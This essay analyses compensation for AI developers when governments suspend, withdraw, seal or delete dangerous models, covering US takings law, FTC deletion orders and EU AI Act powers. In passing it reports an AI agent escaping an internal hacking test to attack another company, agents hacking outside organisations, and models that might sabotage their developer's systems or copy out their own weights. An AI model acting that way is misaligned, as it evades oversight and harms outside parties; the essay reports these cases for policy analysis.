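# Compensating developers when governments order dangerous AI models withdrawn or deleted

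## What the orders do and who bears the loss

A government that judges an AI model too dangerous can order the developer to withdraw or delete it. The developer then loses expected income, as do others who planned around the model. A compensation rule determines how much of that loss the state covers. The issue became practical in June 2026, when an export-control directive forced Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to switch off two new models for all its customers, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

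### Weights and the four orders

The AI models at issue here are very large files of numbers called *weights*. During training, the costly stage of development, computers adjust the weights until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and the necessary computers can run the model. Most customers of the leading companies never hold a copy, but send requests over the internet to a data center that runs the model. The developer can close that service within hours without deleting the weights.

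Developers already retire old models this way for commercial reasons. Anthropic explained in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in line with their number, so it has to retire old models as it releases new ones. Storing weights costs little by comparison, and Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so it can offer a retired model again whenever it likes. Claude Opus 3 was its first model to go through the full retirement process, in January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

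Government orders come in four kinds. A *suspension* requires the developer to stop offering a model temporarily while officials examine the facts. A *withdrawal* requires the developer to stop offering it permanently but lets the developer keep the weights. *Sealed storage* locks the weights away under outside control so that nobody can use or destroy them. *Deletion* requires the developer to destroy every copy of the weights it controls.

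The June 2026 directive worked as a suspension. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 once the government relaxed the controls, which the company could do because it had kept the weights.

After a withdrawal, the developer can still run the model inside the company unless the order forbids that too, so the model may remain both financially useful to its owner and dangerous. Anthropic told prospective investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It added that a model with aims its makers did not intend could, while doing this work, plant weaknesses in the company's systems or in the training of later models.

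Some people want dangerous models deleted because stored weights could still get out. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights by imagining a widely used model that suddenly shows extremely dangerous abilities, such as building biological weapons. The company shuts the model down but keeps the weights, which an outsider might steal or the AI itself might copy out. In the discussion below the essay, a reader proposed keeping such weights in guarded isolation, like the remaining smallpox samples, because researchers may need the dangerous model to learn how it came about. A drawback raised in the same exchange is that a thief could take the stored copy and decrypt it.

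Deletion is the only one of the four that a government cannot undo if it turns out to have been wrong. It also does not reach copies that someone has already stolen, or models whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Outsiders who can only send questions to a model can still train a cheaper one to imitate it, a technique known as distillation. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, counts distillation among the reasons AI companies guard their systems closely.

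Deletion orders already have a history in cases where a company built a model from data it obtained or used unlawfully. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes how government agencies and private litigants have come to seek the destruction of such models. Few people would propose compensating a company for losing the product of its own violation. The question of payment is much harder when a model is dangerous, because its developer may have broken no rule and the dangerous ability may have surprised everyone.

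### Who loses money

The developer loses first and usually most. It has already spent the money to build the model, and the order cuts off the income that was going to repay it. Some of the damage can outlast the order. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its stock-market prospectus that actions like the June directive could recur and bring "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome. Nolan reports that a separate dispute with the Pentagon led the company to warn that customers might delay buying, or not buy at all.

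Investors in the developer lose when its shares fall. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, put the company's valuation at nearly $1 trillion when the directive arrived, and asked whether that price allowed for a government willing to switch off the main product overnight. But shares fall because expected income falls, so a rule that compensated both investors and the developer would pay twice for much of the same harm.

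Cloud hosts, the companies that rent out data centers and resell access to models, lose fees. Their customers may also wait longer to regain access. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on the platforms it controls on July 1, while customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds got it back later, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A host's loss may be modest, since many customers will switch to another model on the same cloud. A host can also have conflicting interests, as Amazon did. By Roytburg's account, it had invested some $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and it also sold rival models. According to media reports she cites, Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable 5 and told the White House.

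Business customers who built their own products on the model can lose far more than they paid for it. The technology news site TechSpot reported that Legion, a San Jose startup that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued over the June directive and said that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. Its software developers, who work in Canada, also lost access, according to Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026). Legion had an obvious reason to describe its position as dire, and the model had been on sale for only three days. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) also found frustration among customers in the cybersecurity and technology industries. Security firms had been relying on such models to find and fix software flaws.

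The last group is users who paid in advance, typically for a month or a year of service. Each loses little, but there can be many of them; Anthropic spoke of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The developer bears their loss if it owes them refunds, but the users bear it if their contract excuses a developer that is obeying a government order. Business contracts can shift losses in the same way, so adding up the claims from all five groups will count some losses more than once.

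### The Takings Clause in outline

In the United States, the legal starting point is the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying *just compensation*. A *taking* is government action that falls under this clause. The clause does not limit what the government may seize. Porcaro (2026) points out in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government can take land, patents or the shares of a company, provided it pays the owner.

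A developer has a respectable argument that its model weights are property under the Takings Clause, though Musser stresses that there are few cases to go on. Copyright probably does not cover weights, Musser argues, because they come out of a mathematical process and have no human author, and patents protect only inventions that an applicant can define quite specifically. That leaves trade secret law, which protects valuable information for as long as its owner keeps it secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that pesticide makers had given to a regulator, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property under the Clause.

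A regulation can amount to a taking even if the government seizes nothing. The Supreme Court accepted in *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922) that this happens when a regulation goes too far. The Washington Examiner's *The government took your property without buying it* treats that decision as the start of a line of cases in which owners have found it very hard to collect compensation. Technology companies have still tried the argument. *TakeTok* recounts that when Congress told TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, TikTok claimed, among other things, that the law took its property without payment.

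The words "public use" in the Takings Clause are hard to apply to dangerous things. When the state orders a developer to delete a dangerous model, the public is safer but nobody uses the weights, whereas the public does use a road built on land the state has taken. Merrill, a law professor at Columbia, reads the clause as requiring payment when the state takes property as a building block in a publicly authorized project. On that reading, a deletion order looks unlike a taking. A related and older idea supports the same conclusion. Governments have a general power to protect health and safety, the *police power*, and people have often said that its use requires no compensation. Neither idea settles every case, and much of the legal argument about AI models is over how broadly they apply.

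Just compensation usually means market value. In Porcaro's example, if a company has 100 million shares trading at $2, the government can take all of them for $200 million. A single AI model has no such price, because developers sell access to their best models but hardly ever sell the weights. Somebody therefore has to estimate what a buyer would have paid.

The payments discussed so far are those the constitution requires. A legislature can also choose to pay where the constitution does not require it, through a statutory payment called an *indemnity*. Congress has done this for makers and holders of banned pesticides. When the constitution requires payment, the property owner can sue for it, and a statute cannot set it lower. With an indemnity, the legislature decides who receives payment, how much, and on what terms. It could include customers such as Legion, who own no part of the weights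 and would have trouble claiming that anyone took their property. It could also attach a *timely-notice condition*, which denies the indemnity to a producer who knew of a danger, did not report it promptly and went on producing.

### Two questions and an invented case

An order to withdraw or delete a model raises two questions. The first is whether the government must pay the owner for the loss that order has caused. The second is how paying, or refusing to pay, affects whether developers look for danger and report what they find, including all those who have received no order yet and are watching what happens to those who have. A numerical example shows how much the answers to these questions can differ.

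This example is invented. A developer has spent $1.0 billion on a model and expects it to bring in another $1.5 billion in net income (revenue minus running costs) over the next 12 months. A successor then replaces it.

If the income arrives evenly, at $125 million a month, an order on the first day of the 12 months has these effects:

| Order | Where the weights are afterwards | Net income lost | What else the developer loses |
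|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension for three months | With the developer | $375 million | Customers who do not come back |
| Withdrawal | With the developer | $1.5 billion | Any later sales of the model |
| Sealed storage | Locked away under outside control | $1.5 billion | Use of the model inside the company while the seal holds |
| Deletion | Destroyed, unless a copy has escaped | $1.5 billion | Use of the model inside the company, for good |

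The developer cannot make up for a suspension by selling the model for longer, because the successor still arrives on schedule. A suspension that lasted the full 12 months would cost as much in sales as a withdrawal. Adding the $1.0 billion to the $1.5 billion would overstate the loss, because the income would have repaid the spending.

Suppose an engineer at this company suspects the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and proposes a test. Suppose too that the courts have held that the government owes nothing when it bans a dangerous model. That may be sound law, but under it the company loses $1.5 billion if the test confirms the suspicion and it reports the result honestly. If it skips the test, it loses nothing as long as nobody else finds out. If the danger is real and stays hidden, strangers bear most of the harm, and insurance may not cover it. Nolan reports that Anthropic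 told investors the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

A promise of payment has the opposite weakness. If the state will always make good the full $1.5 billion, the company loses nothing by reporting, but it also has less reason to avoid building a dangerous model. Economists call this *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. A badly chosen amount can even make an order profitable for the company. If the state pays a flat $1.0 billion, the cost of development, whenever the order comes, the payment equals the model's remaining income after four months. The company gains from any order after that, and an order at six months leaves it $250 million better off.

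The June 2026 suspension offers only a little evidence of how strongly real developers respond to such sums. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that orders of this kind have a "chilling effect" on research and that OpenAI, a rival developer, might think twice before shipping its next model. This is one analyst's guess, made within days of the event, and it concerns releasing models more than testing them. Amazon's reported part in the suspension matters more for the engineer's test, because a developer that decides not to look for a danger is relying on its investors, hosts and competitors not to look either.

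## Choosing the order and the legal power behind it

The amount of any compensation depends first on which order the government gives. To choose well, officials need to know where the danger arises. Customers may misuse the model through the developer's service, the model may do damage while the developer's own staff use it, or someone may steal the weights. Each of the four orders addresses only some of these dangers, and an order that goes further than the danger requires destroys value without improving safety.

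### Suspension, withdrawal and sealed storage

A suspension suits a new or disputed finding, because officials can lift it if they turn out to be wrong. It needs an end date. Without one, officials can let it run until it amounts to a withdrawal they never had to justify.

Inspectors can check a suspension largely from outside, by trying to use the model as a customer would. A dishonest developer could offer the same weights under a new name, so inspectors should record the model's answers to a fixed set of questions before the suspension and compare them with the answers of any model the company sells afterward. Private contracts with large customers are harder to see, so inspectors would need the company's billing and computing records to check them.

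Withdrawing a model permanently ends the danger from customers' use, but not from the company's own use. In July 2026, for example, an AI agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model that OpenAI had not yet released. The agent had broken out of an internal test of hacking ability. No customer had access to the unreleased model, so an order to take it off the market would have changed nothing. An order aimed at this kind of danger has to forbid or restrict use inside the company. Inspectors can't check compliance with such an order from outside, so they need access to the data centers where the model could run.

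Reversing a withdrawal is technically simple, but it may come too late to restore the model's commercial value. Customers will have moved to other products, and after a year the model may be obsolete.

Sealed storage stops all use, inside and outside the company, but leaves the risk of theft. In one possible design, the developer encrypts the weights, erases the unencrypted copies, and splits the key between itself, the regulator and a court, so that none of them can open the file alone. Inspectors record the file's *cryptographic fingerprint*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and check it again periodically. A match shows that the sealed copy is intact, but not whether the developer made another copy before the sealing.

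Sealing could also let Anthropic obey a safety order and still keep its promise to preserve the weights of its released models. A deletion order would force it to break that promise. Sealed weights would also remain available as evidence. If the developer challenges the order in court, the weights are the best proof of what the model can do, and an expert may need them to estimate what a buyer would have paid.

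Officials who seal a model can still delete it later by destroying the key, but each year of storage gives thieves another year to try to steal it. Whether to seal or delete at once depends on how likely the finding of danger is to be wrong and how much harm a theft could do. The invented developer's model would bring in $1.5 billion, so if there is a 10 percent chance that the finding is wrong, the ability to restore the model is worth at most $150 million. If storage adds a 1-in-1,000 chance that a thief takes the weights and does harm with them, sealing is the better choice as long as that harm would stay below $150 billion. A model that helps with ordinary hacking would probably do less harm than that, but one that could help someone start a pandemic may do more. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, but officials who order deletion should at least have to state roughly what they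 assume.

### What deletion can reach

Deletion removes the danger of theft as well as the danger of use, but only if it reaches every copy. This is hard because companies back up valuable files automatically, often to another site. Cloud hosts also keep working copies on many machines, and partners that test or adapt the model may hold more. An order addressed only to the developer should therefore require it to tell hosts and partners to erase their copies, and to collect written confirmation that they have.

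Weights are also easy to carry off. The largest models may have hundreds of billions of weights, according to Wilf-Townsend. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a model with 500 billion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Inspectors can build an inventory from storage and access records, watch the erasure at each site, search for files with the model's fingerprint, and take sworn statements from everyone who had access, but they cannot prove that no secret copy exists. The fingerprint search finds only exact copies, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Encryption helps more if the developer used it from the start, because destroying the keys then makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. A government that expects to order deletions could require developers to encrypt stored weights and keep a register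 of copies long before any order arrives. If it pays compensation, it could also withhold part of the money until the hosts and partners confirm the erasure.

Models derived from the dangerous one are a further difficulty. Developers and customers often *fine-tune* a model, which means training a copy further for a particular job, and others may have *distilled* it, which means training a cheaper model to imitate it. Both processes produce new weights that may keep the dangerous ability, and an order that names only the original would leave them in use. But an order against every model the original helped build could cover most of a company's later products, since developers use existing models to help build new ones. It would be more sensible to suspend the derived models, test each for the dangerous ability, and delete those that have it.

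The developer also still knows how to build the model. With the same data and code, it could train a similar one, probably at a lower cost. A deletion order without a ban on retraining may therefore only delay a similar model. To address this problem, Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider secrecy rules for AI research, modeled on those for nuclear science, alongside government approval of new models.

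If the developer has published the weights, the most a government can do is stop the developer and download sites from distributing more copies. Destroying the developer's own copy would cost the company little, because other copies would remain in circulation. Its main loss would be any income from running the model for customers, and it would lose that income under a withdrawal order too.

### Deletion as a remedy for wrongdoing

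The main American experience with deleting models comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. Its first such order, in 2019, was against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected Facebook users' personal information under false pretenses and used it to train ad-targeting algorithms. The FTC required the company to destroy the data and any algorithm that came from it "in whole or in part".

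Similar orders followed, and Wilf-Townsend traces them up to January 2025. One was against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained a face recognition system on its users' pictures and misled users into thinking it deleted their photos when they deactivated their accounts. Another was against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which had gathered children's information through a weight-loss app. The camera maker Ring and the education company Edmodo received deletion orders in 2023. The FTC has not used the remedy every time it could have. In a 2023 case over children's voice recordings, it let Amazon keep the models already built for its Alexa assistant.

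None of these companies had a plausible claim to payment. FTC officials justify the orders on the principle that a company should not profit from data it obtained illegally, and a payment equal to the model's value would return that profit. Most of the companies had also consented to the orders, because the FTC settles nearly all its privacy cases. The settlements are of limited use as precedent, because no statute specifically provides for model deletion and by 2025 no court had ruled on whether the FTC's general power to seek injunctions against unfair or deceptive practices extends to it.

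The FTC words the principle so broadly that any unlawful training data, however little, can justify deleting a whole model. Wilf-Townsend imagines that Shakespeare's works had been unlawful training material for OpenAI's GPT-4. They would make up about 0.000009 percent of the text that OpenAI reportedly used, so deleting the model would take away vastly more than the company had gained from the violation. He wants courts to weigh how culpable the company was, how much each side would suffer, and whether a milder remedy would do.

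Because of this imbalance, a government worried about a dangerous model might be tempted to look for a small data violation and order deletion on that ground, avoiding the question of payment. The violation would be a pretext, and it would justify withholding payment only for the small part of the model's value that came from the unlawful data.

The FTC case closest to a safety order is the one against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. In 2024 the agency required Rite Aid to delete models built from customers' photos and videos, after charging that the company's face recognition system was biased and had misidentified customers as criminals. The harm came from what the system did, as well as from the data behind it. But the FTC accused Rite Aid of breaking the law, so the case gives little guidance on how to treat a developer that tested carefully, broke no rule, and found that its model could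 help make a weapon.

Copyright law offers another route to deletion. The Copyright Act allows a court to order the destruction of items that someone could use to make unlawful copies, and language models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training text word for word. The New York Times relied on this provision in its suit against OpenAI, asking for the destruction of all models that incorporate its articles. A judge may refuse such a request after applying the usual test for a permanent injunction: whether the plaintiff has suffered irreparable injury, whether money would be an inadequate remedy, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires. An infringer whose model the court destroys has no good claim to payment, since the court is protecting someone else's property. But the court would consider the model's danger to the public only under the last part of the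 test, and only if a copyright owner had already sued.

### Article 93 of the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act includes a power designed for this purpose. It applies to *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under Article 93, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, may ask the provider of such a model to restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Unlike a withdrawal, a recall also covers copies that customers already have.

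The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus but left this power unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 93* page shows no amendment to it as of July 27, 2026. The power took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to talk with providers first and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

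Article 93 lets the European Commission request measures from a provider, though deletion is not on the list. The Commission's *Article 101* page sets the maximum fine for intentionally or negligently failing to comply at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue", and if the provider of a high-risk model offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make the offer binding. A provider could presumably offer to seal its weights in this way.

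Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to act where "necessary and appropriate", and its wording does not make a withdrawal depend on any violation by the provider. The Commission could therefore use this power against a developer that had done nothing wrong. The article also does not provide for paying the provider, so any claim for compensation would rest on European property rights.

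In urgent cases, by contrast, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure when there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, but only if it finds on first examination that the provider has infringed the Act. The regulation also allows unusually deep inspection. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the weights and the computers that host them, including access beyond what the provider's own employees have. A similar right of access would make it much easier to check that a company had stopped using a withdrawn model internally.

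The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman who was asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

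By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers disagree about the Act's reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The doubt is understandable, because restricting a model's availability on the market does little about a model that is not yet on the market.

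### Proposals in the United States

The United States has no comparable law. It used export controls for the June 2026 suspension. Mark and Scher argue that a general system of government approval would need new legislation. Courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance. Under the system Mark and Scher examine, a developer would have to show that a model is safe before training it, publishing its weights or selling access to it. They expect such a system to survive a free-speech challenge, partly because the First Amendment probably does not protect weights.

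Requiring approval in advance would also change the loss to be compensated. If officials stop the hypothetical developer before training, it gives up $1.5 billion in income but saves the $1.0 billion it would have spent, so it is $500 million worse off. Stopping it on the day of release, after that money is spent, would leave it $1.5 billion worse off. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define exactly what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when that entitlement begins. Their aim is fair procedure, but a clear definition would probably also narrow later compensation claims.

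The most detailed recent bill is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that might cause catastrophic harm. Lieu describes a shutdown as a last resort, for cases where no lesser restriction would work. Trying lesser restrictions first would also reduce any compensation Congress decided to pay.

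Under the bill, a company that ignored a shutdown order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, Roll Call reports. The hypothetical model earns about $4 million a day, so its developer would have a strong financial reason to obey. Roll Call does not mention any payment to a developer that obeys.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The negotiators also discussed a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were meeting it, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol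 Hill*, reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

This duty could help whoever writes a compensation rule. A developer that had neglected it would have a weak claim to payment, much like the companies in the FTC cases, while one that had met it and still ended up with a dangerous model would have a much stronger claim. So far, the American debate has concentrated on whether the government may block a model. Mark and Scher examine the litigation risks under free speech, administrative law, due process and equal protection, but leave out the Takings Clause. If Congress creates a blocking power without an indemnity, developers will have to rely on the Constitution alone for any claim to compensation.

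### Matching the order to the danger

| Situation | Suitable order | Legal power in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is new or disputed | Suspension with an end date | EU: interim measure, if the provider appears to have infringed the AI Act. US: export controls, as in June 2026 |
| Customers' use is dangerous, but the company can use the model safely | Withdrawal | EU: Article 93. US: proposals in Congress |
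| All use is dangerous, but the finding may be wrong or researchers need the model | Sealed storage | EU: possibly a binding commitment under Article 93. US: agreement with the developer |
| The danger is well established, theft would be catastrophic, and inspectors can account for the copies | Deletion | EU: not among the Article 93 measures. US: FTC and copyright remedies for wrongdoing only |
| The weights are already public | None of the four removes the danger | Governments can still try to stop further downloads |

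## Testing an order to take a model off the market

Congress has not passed a law indemnifying AI developers, so a company that wants payment for a suspension or withdrawal has to argue that the order was a taking. It must sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large money claims against the US government, and appeals go to the Federal Circuit. The claim is difficult because the government has seized nothing and the developer still has the weights.

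Judges usually evaluate restrictions of this kind with a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court held that New York did not have to compensate the owner of Grand Central Terminal for refusing to let it build an office tower on top of the station. Under the *Penn Central test*, judges weigh the restriction's economic impact on the owner, its interference with *investment-backed expectations* (what the owner could reasonably count on when it invested), and the *character* of the government's action, including its purpose and how it spreads the burden. They have no formula for combining these factors, but they look for restrictions so severe that they amount to seizing the property. A separate rule, for regulations that destroy all of a property's value, matters more for orders to delete a model.

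### Rose Acre Farms

The Federal Circuit applied the test to a dangerous product in a dispute over eggs. In 1990, responding to a rise in human salmonella infections, the Department of Agriculture restricted eggs from farms that investigators had linked to outbreaks and that then tested positive. Rose Acre, an egg producer, had three such farms. For 25 months, one or more of them could sell eggs only for pasteurization. The company had to divert about 43 percent of the three farms' eggs to that market, where they sold for about 10 percent less than fresh table eggs.

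Rose Acre sued in 1992. The trial court awarded it about $6.2 million, but the Federal Circuit sent the case back. The trial court then awarded $5.4 million, or $8.7 million with interest and costs. In 2009 the Federal Circuit reversed that award, so Rose Acre received no compensation.

In *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States*, Chief Judge Michel (2009) explained that the trial judge was wrong to rely on the 219 percent fall in profits on the eggs, because a percentage fall in profit depends heavily on how thin the profit was to begin with. In one of Michel's examples, an item costs $3.00 to make and sells for $3.20. A rule that lowers the price to $3.00 eliminates all of the profit but only about 6 percent of the value. He therefore gave most weight to the value of the eggs, and Rose Acre could cite no case in which a court had called a 10 percent loss severe.

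The company's expectations counted in its favor because experts had believed that salmonella entered eggs only through cracked shells, and the new rules rested on the discovery that hens could pass it to their eggs. But the character of the action counted strongly for the government, because infected eggs could cause serious illness or death and the rules covered almost every egg producer in the country. Michel wrote that when the purpose is public health, governments have "the greatest leeway to act without the need to compensate".

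Michel compared two other cases. In *Maritrans*, a shipping company's single-hulled oil tankers lost 13.1 percent of their value when Congress phased out such ships after the Exxon Valdez spill, and the company received no compensation. In *Yancey*, a quarantine for a bird flu that posed little risk to people cost turkey breeders 77 percent of the value of a healthy flock, and the government had to compensate them.

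Rose Acre also argued that testing the eggs themselves would have been less burdensome. Michel refused to consider this, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2005 that courts should not consider a regulation's effectiveness in a takings case. The same rule would stop an AI developer from winning compensation by proving that a better filter would have solved the problem. The developer would have to use that argument to challenge the order itself.

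### Applying the test to a model

The economic impact of an order depends on what the judge compares the loss with. Michel noted that lost income may be a useful measure for an asset whose value comes from future revenue, and an AI model is that kind of asset. The hypothetical developer's model should bring in $1.5 billion in net income over its 12 months on sale, so it is worth roughly that much on the first day. An 18-day suspension, the length of the one in June 2026, would cost about $74 million, or 5 percent of that value.

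A permanent withdrawal would cost the company nearly all of the model's value, though it could still use the model internally. If internal use is worth $200 million of a total of $1.7 billion, the company loses the other $1.5 billion, or 88 percent. A loss of this size does not guarantee compensation. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking without compensation, although it cost a brickyard owner 87.5 percent of his land's value.

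| Order in the invented case | Net income lost | Share of the model's value | Closest decided case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension for 18 days | $74 million | 5% | *Rose Acre*: about 10%, no payment |
| Suspension for three months | $375 million | 25% | *Maritrans*: 13.1%, no payment |
| Suspension for nine months | $1.125 billion | 75% | *Yancey*: 77%, payment, little danger to people |
| Permanent withdrawal | $1.5 billion | 88%, if internal use is worth $200 million | *Hadacheck*: 87.5%, no payment |

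These shares count only the one model, with internal use included in the last row. The government would prefer to compare the loss with the whole company's business. If all the developer's models bring in $6 billion a year, a withdrawal that costs $1.5 billion takes only 25 percent of that. In *Rose Acre* the judges considered all the eggs from the three farms together, without separating each hen house or counting the company's other six farms. By analogy, a single model with its own price looks like a sensible unit. A developer that sells one subscription covering several models would have more trouble separating the suspended model's income from the rest.

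The loss of customers who leave during a suspension and never return would probably not count. Michel treated most of Rose Acre's wider business losses, such as the disruption of its production schedule, as consequential damages, which a takings award generally does not cover.

Whether a suspension is temporary matters less for a model than for land. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, partly because land can recover its value when a ban ends. A model that a successor will soon replace is more like the eggs, for which Michel thought the fall in value mattered more than the length of the restriction. The useful measure is the share of the model's selling life that the order consumed. If that share is large enough for a taking, the government must pay for the time the order was in force, even if it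 later lifts the order, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *First English* (1987).

A developer's expectations depend on the law when it spent the money. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court rejected the company's claim over data it submitted after a statute set out how the government could use them. A developer that trained its model before any government had blocked one can fairly argue that it did not foresee the order. That argument weakens with each new order and statute, and a company that trains a model in 2027 will know what happened in June 2026.

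The developer's own warnings may also count against it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who argued that Anthropic had made the government's case by describing its product as a weapon. If judges accepted this reasoning, a developer that spoke openly about danger would have a weaker claim than one that kept quiet.

The character of the action will usually favor the government, because preventing cyberattacks or biological weapons is a safety purpose. But the evidence of danger may be weaker than in *Rose Acre*, where investigators had traced outbreaks to all three farms. An order against an AI model may rest on a laboratory test, before anyone has been hurt. Michel also stopped short of holding that the government can avoid all liability for seizing food merely by declaring it dangerous.

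On these factors, the 18-day suspension is almost certainly not a taking. A court could rule either way on the permanent withdrawal. The developer's case is strongest if it trained the model before anyone expected such orders, the model earns little from internal use, and its danger remains speculative.

### Lost permits and lost contracts

A developer can lose before a judge weighs any of these factors if the judge decides that the developer owned no property the government could have taken. American Vanguard, a pesticide maker that sold fungicides based on the chemical PCNB, lost this way.

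In 1993 American Vanguard found an impurity in its PCNB products and told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which assigned the report for routine review but took no other action. In 2009 the EPA learned that Australian researchers had found dioxins, a group of toxic compounds, in PCNB products. Tests on American Vanguard's samples also found dioxin. In August 2010, shortly before the company's busiest months, September and October, the EPA ordered it to stop selling its PCNB products immediately because the formula the company had filed with the agency did not list the impurity.

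A federal district court voided the order in August 2011, finding that the EPA official who issued it had no authority to do so. American Vanguard resumed sales that November, after the EPA approved a revised registration, but the company said it had lost business that would take many years to recover. In 2016 it sued for compensation.

In *American Vanguard Corporation v. United States of America* (2019), Senior Judge Hodges dismissed the company's claim. The company had defined its property as its whole domestic business in the pesticide PCNB, including factories, know-how, customer lists and sales. Hodges held that it had no property right in that business, because selling a pesticide in the United States requires EPA permission and nobody has a property right to use things in a way that the EPA believes will harm the public. He therefore did not consider the Penn Central factors.

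Hodges relied on *Mitchell Arms* (1993), in which the government had suspended and then revoked a company's permits to import assault rifles. The Federal Circuit held that the company still owned its rifles and had lost only the chance to sell them in the United States. The court called that chance a *collateral interest*, meaning an advantage that comes with owning property but is not part of it. *Huntleigh* (2008) applied similar reasoning to contracts. Huntleigh, a company that screened airline passengers, lost its contracts with the airlines when Congress made screening a federal job after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Federal Circuit held that the government had only removed the need for the contracts and had not taken them.

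Courts draw this line for a practical reason. Almost every regulation hurts somebody's sales or contracts, and a government that had to pay each time would hesitate to pass useful laws. The line is especially hard on an AI developer's customers. A startup that built its product on a suspended model has lost the benefit of its contract with the developer. The Supreme Court refused to compensate that kind of loss in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), after the government requisitioned steel that a company had contracted to buy.

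The developer itself can argue more strongly that the right to sell came with owning the weights, because no American statute required a license to sell an AI model domestically in 2026. It should also base its claim on the weights and the trade secrets in them, rather than make American Vanguard's broad claim to a "business". The argument is weaker for exports, because *Mitchell Arms* rested on Congress's power over foreign trade. Hodges's ruling does not bind other judges, but his reasoning would be more persuasive if Congress required developers to obtain approval before selling a model, so such a law could weaken claims for compensation even if it did not mention them.

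### Orders that turn out to be unlawful

A developer will often believe that the order against it was illegal as well as costly. The government used to respond to such claims by arguing that a taking has to be an act of the government, and that an official who exceeds the law is not acting for the government. On that view, a more serious legal error by the official would weaken the owner's claim to payment.

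American Vanguard overcame this argument in *American Vanguard Corporation v. The United States* (2017), where a Court of Federal Claims judge let its suit go ahead even though another court had already voided the EPA's order. He cited *Del-Rio* (1998), in which the Federal Circuit held that a legal mistake does not by itself make an official's conduct unauthorized for takings purposes.

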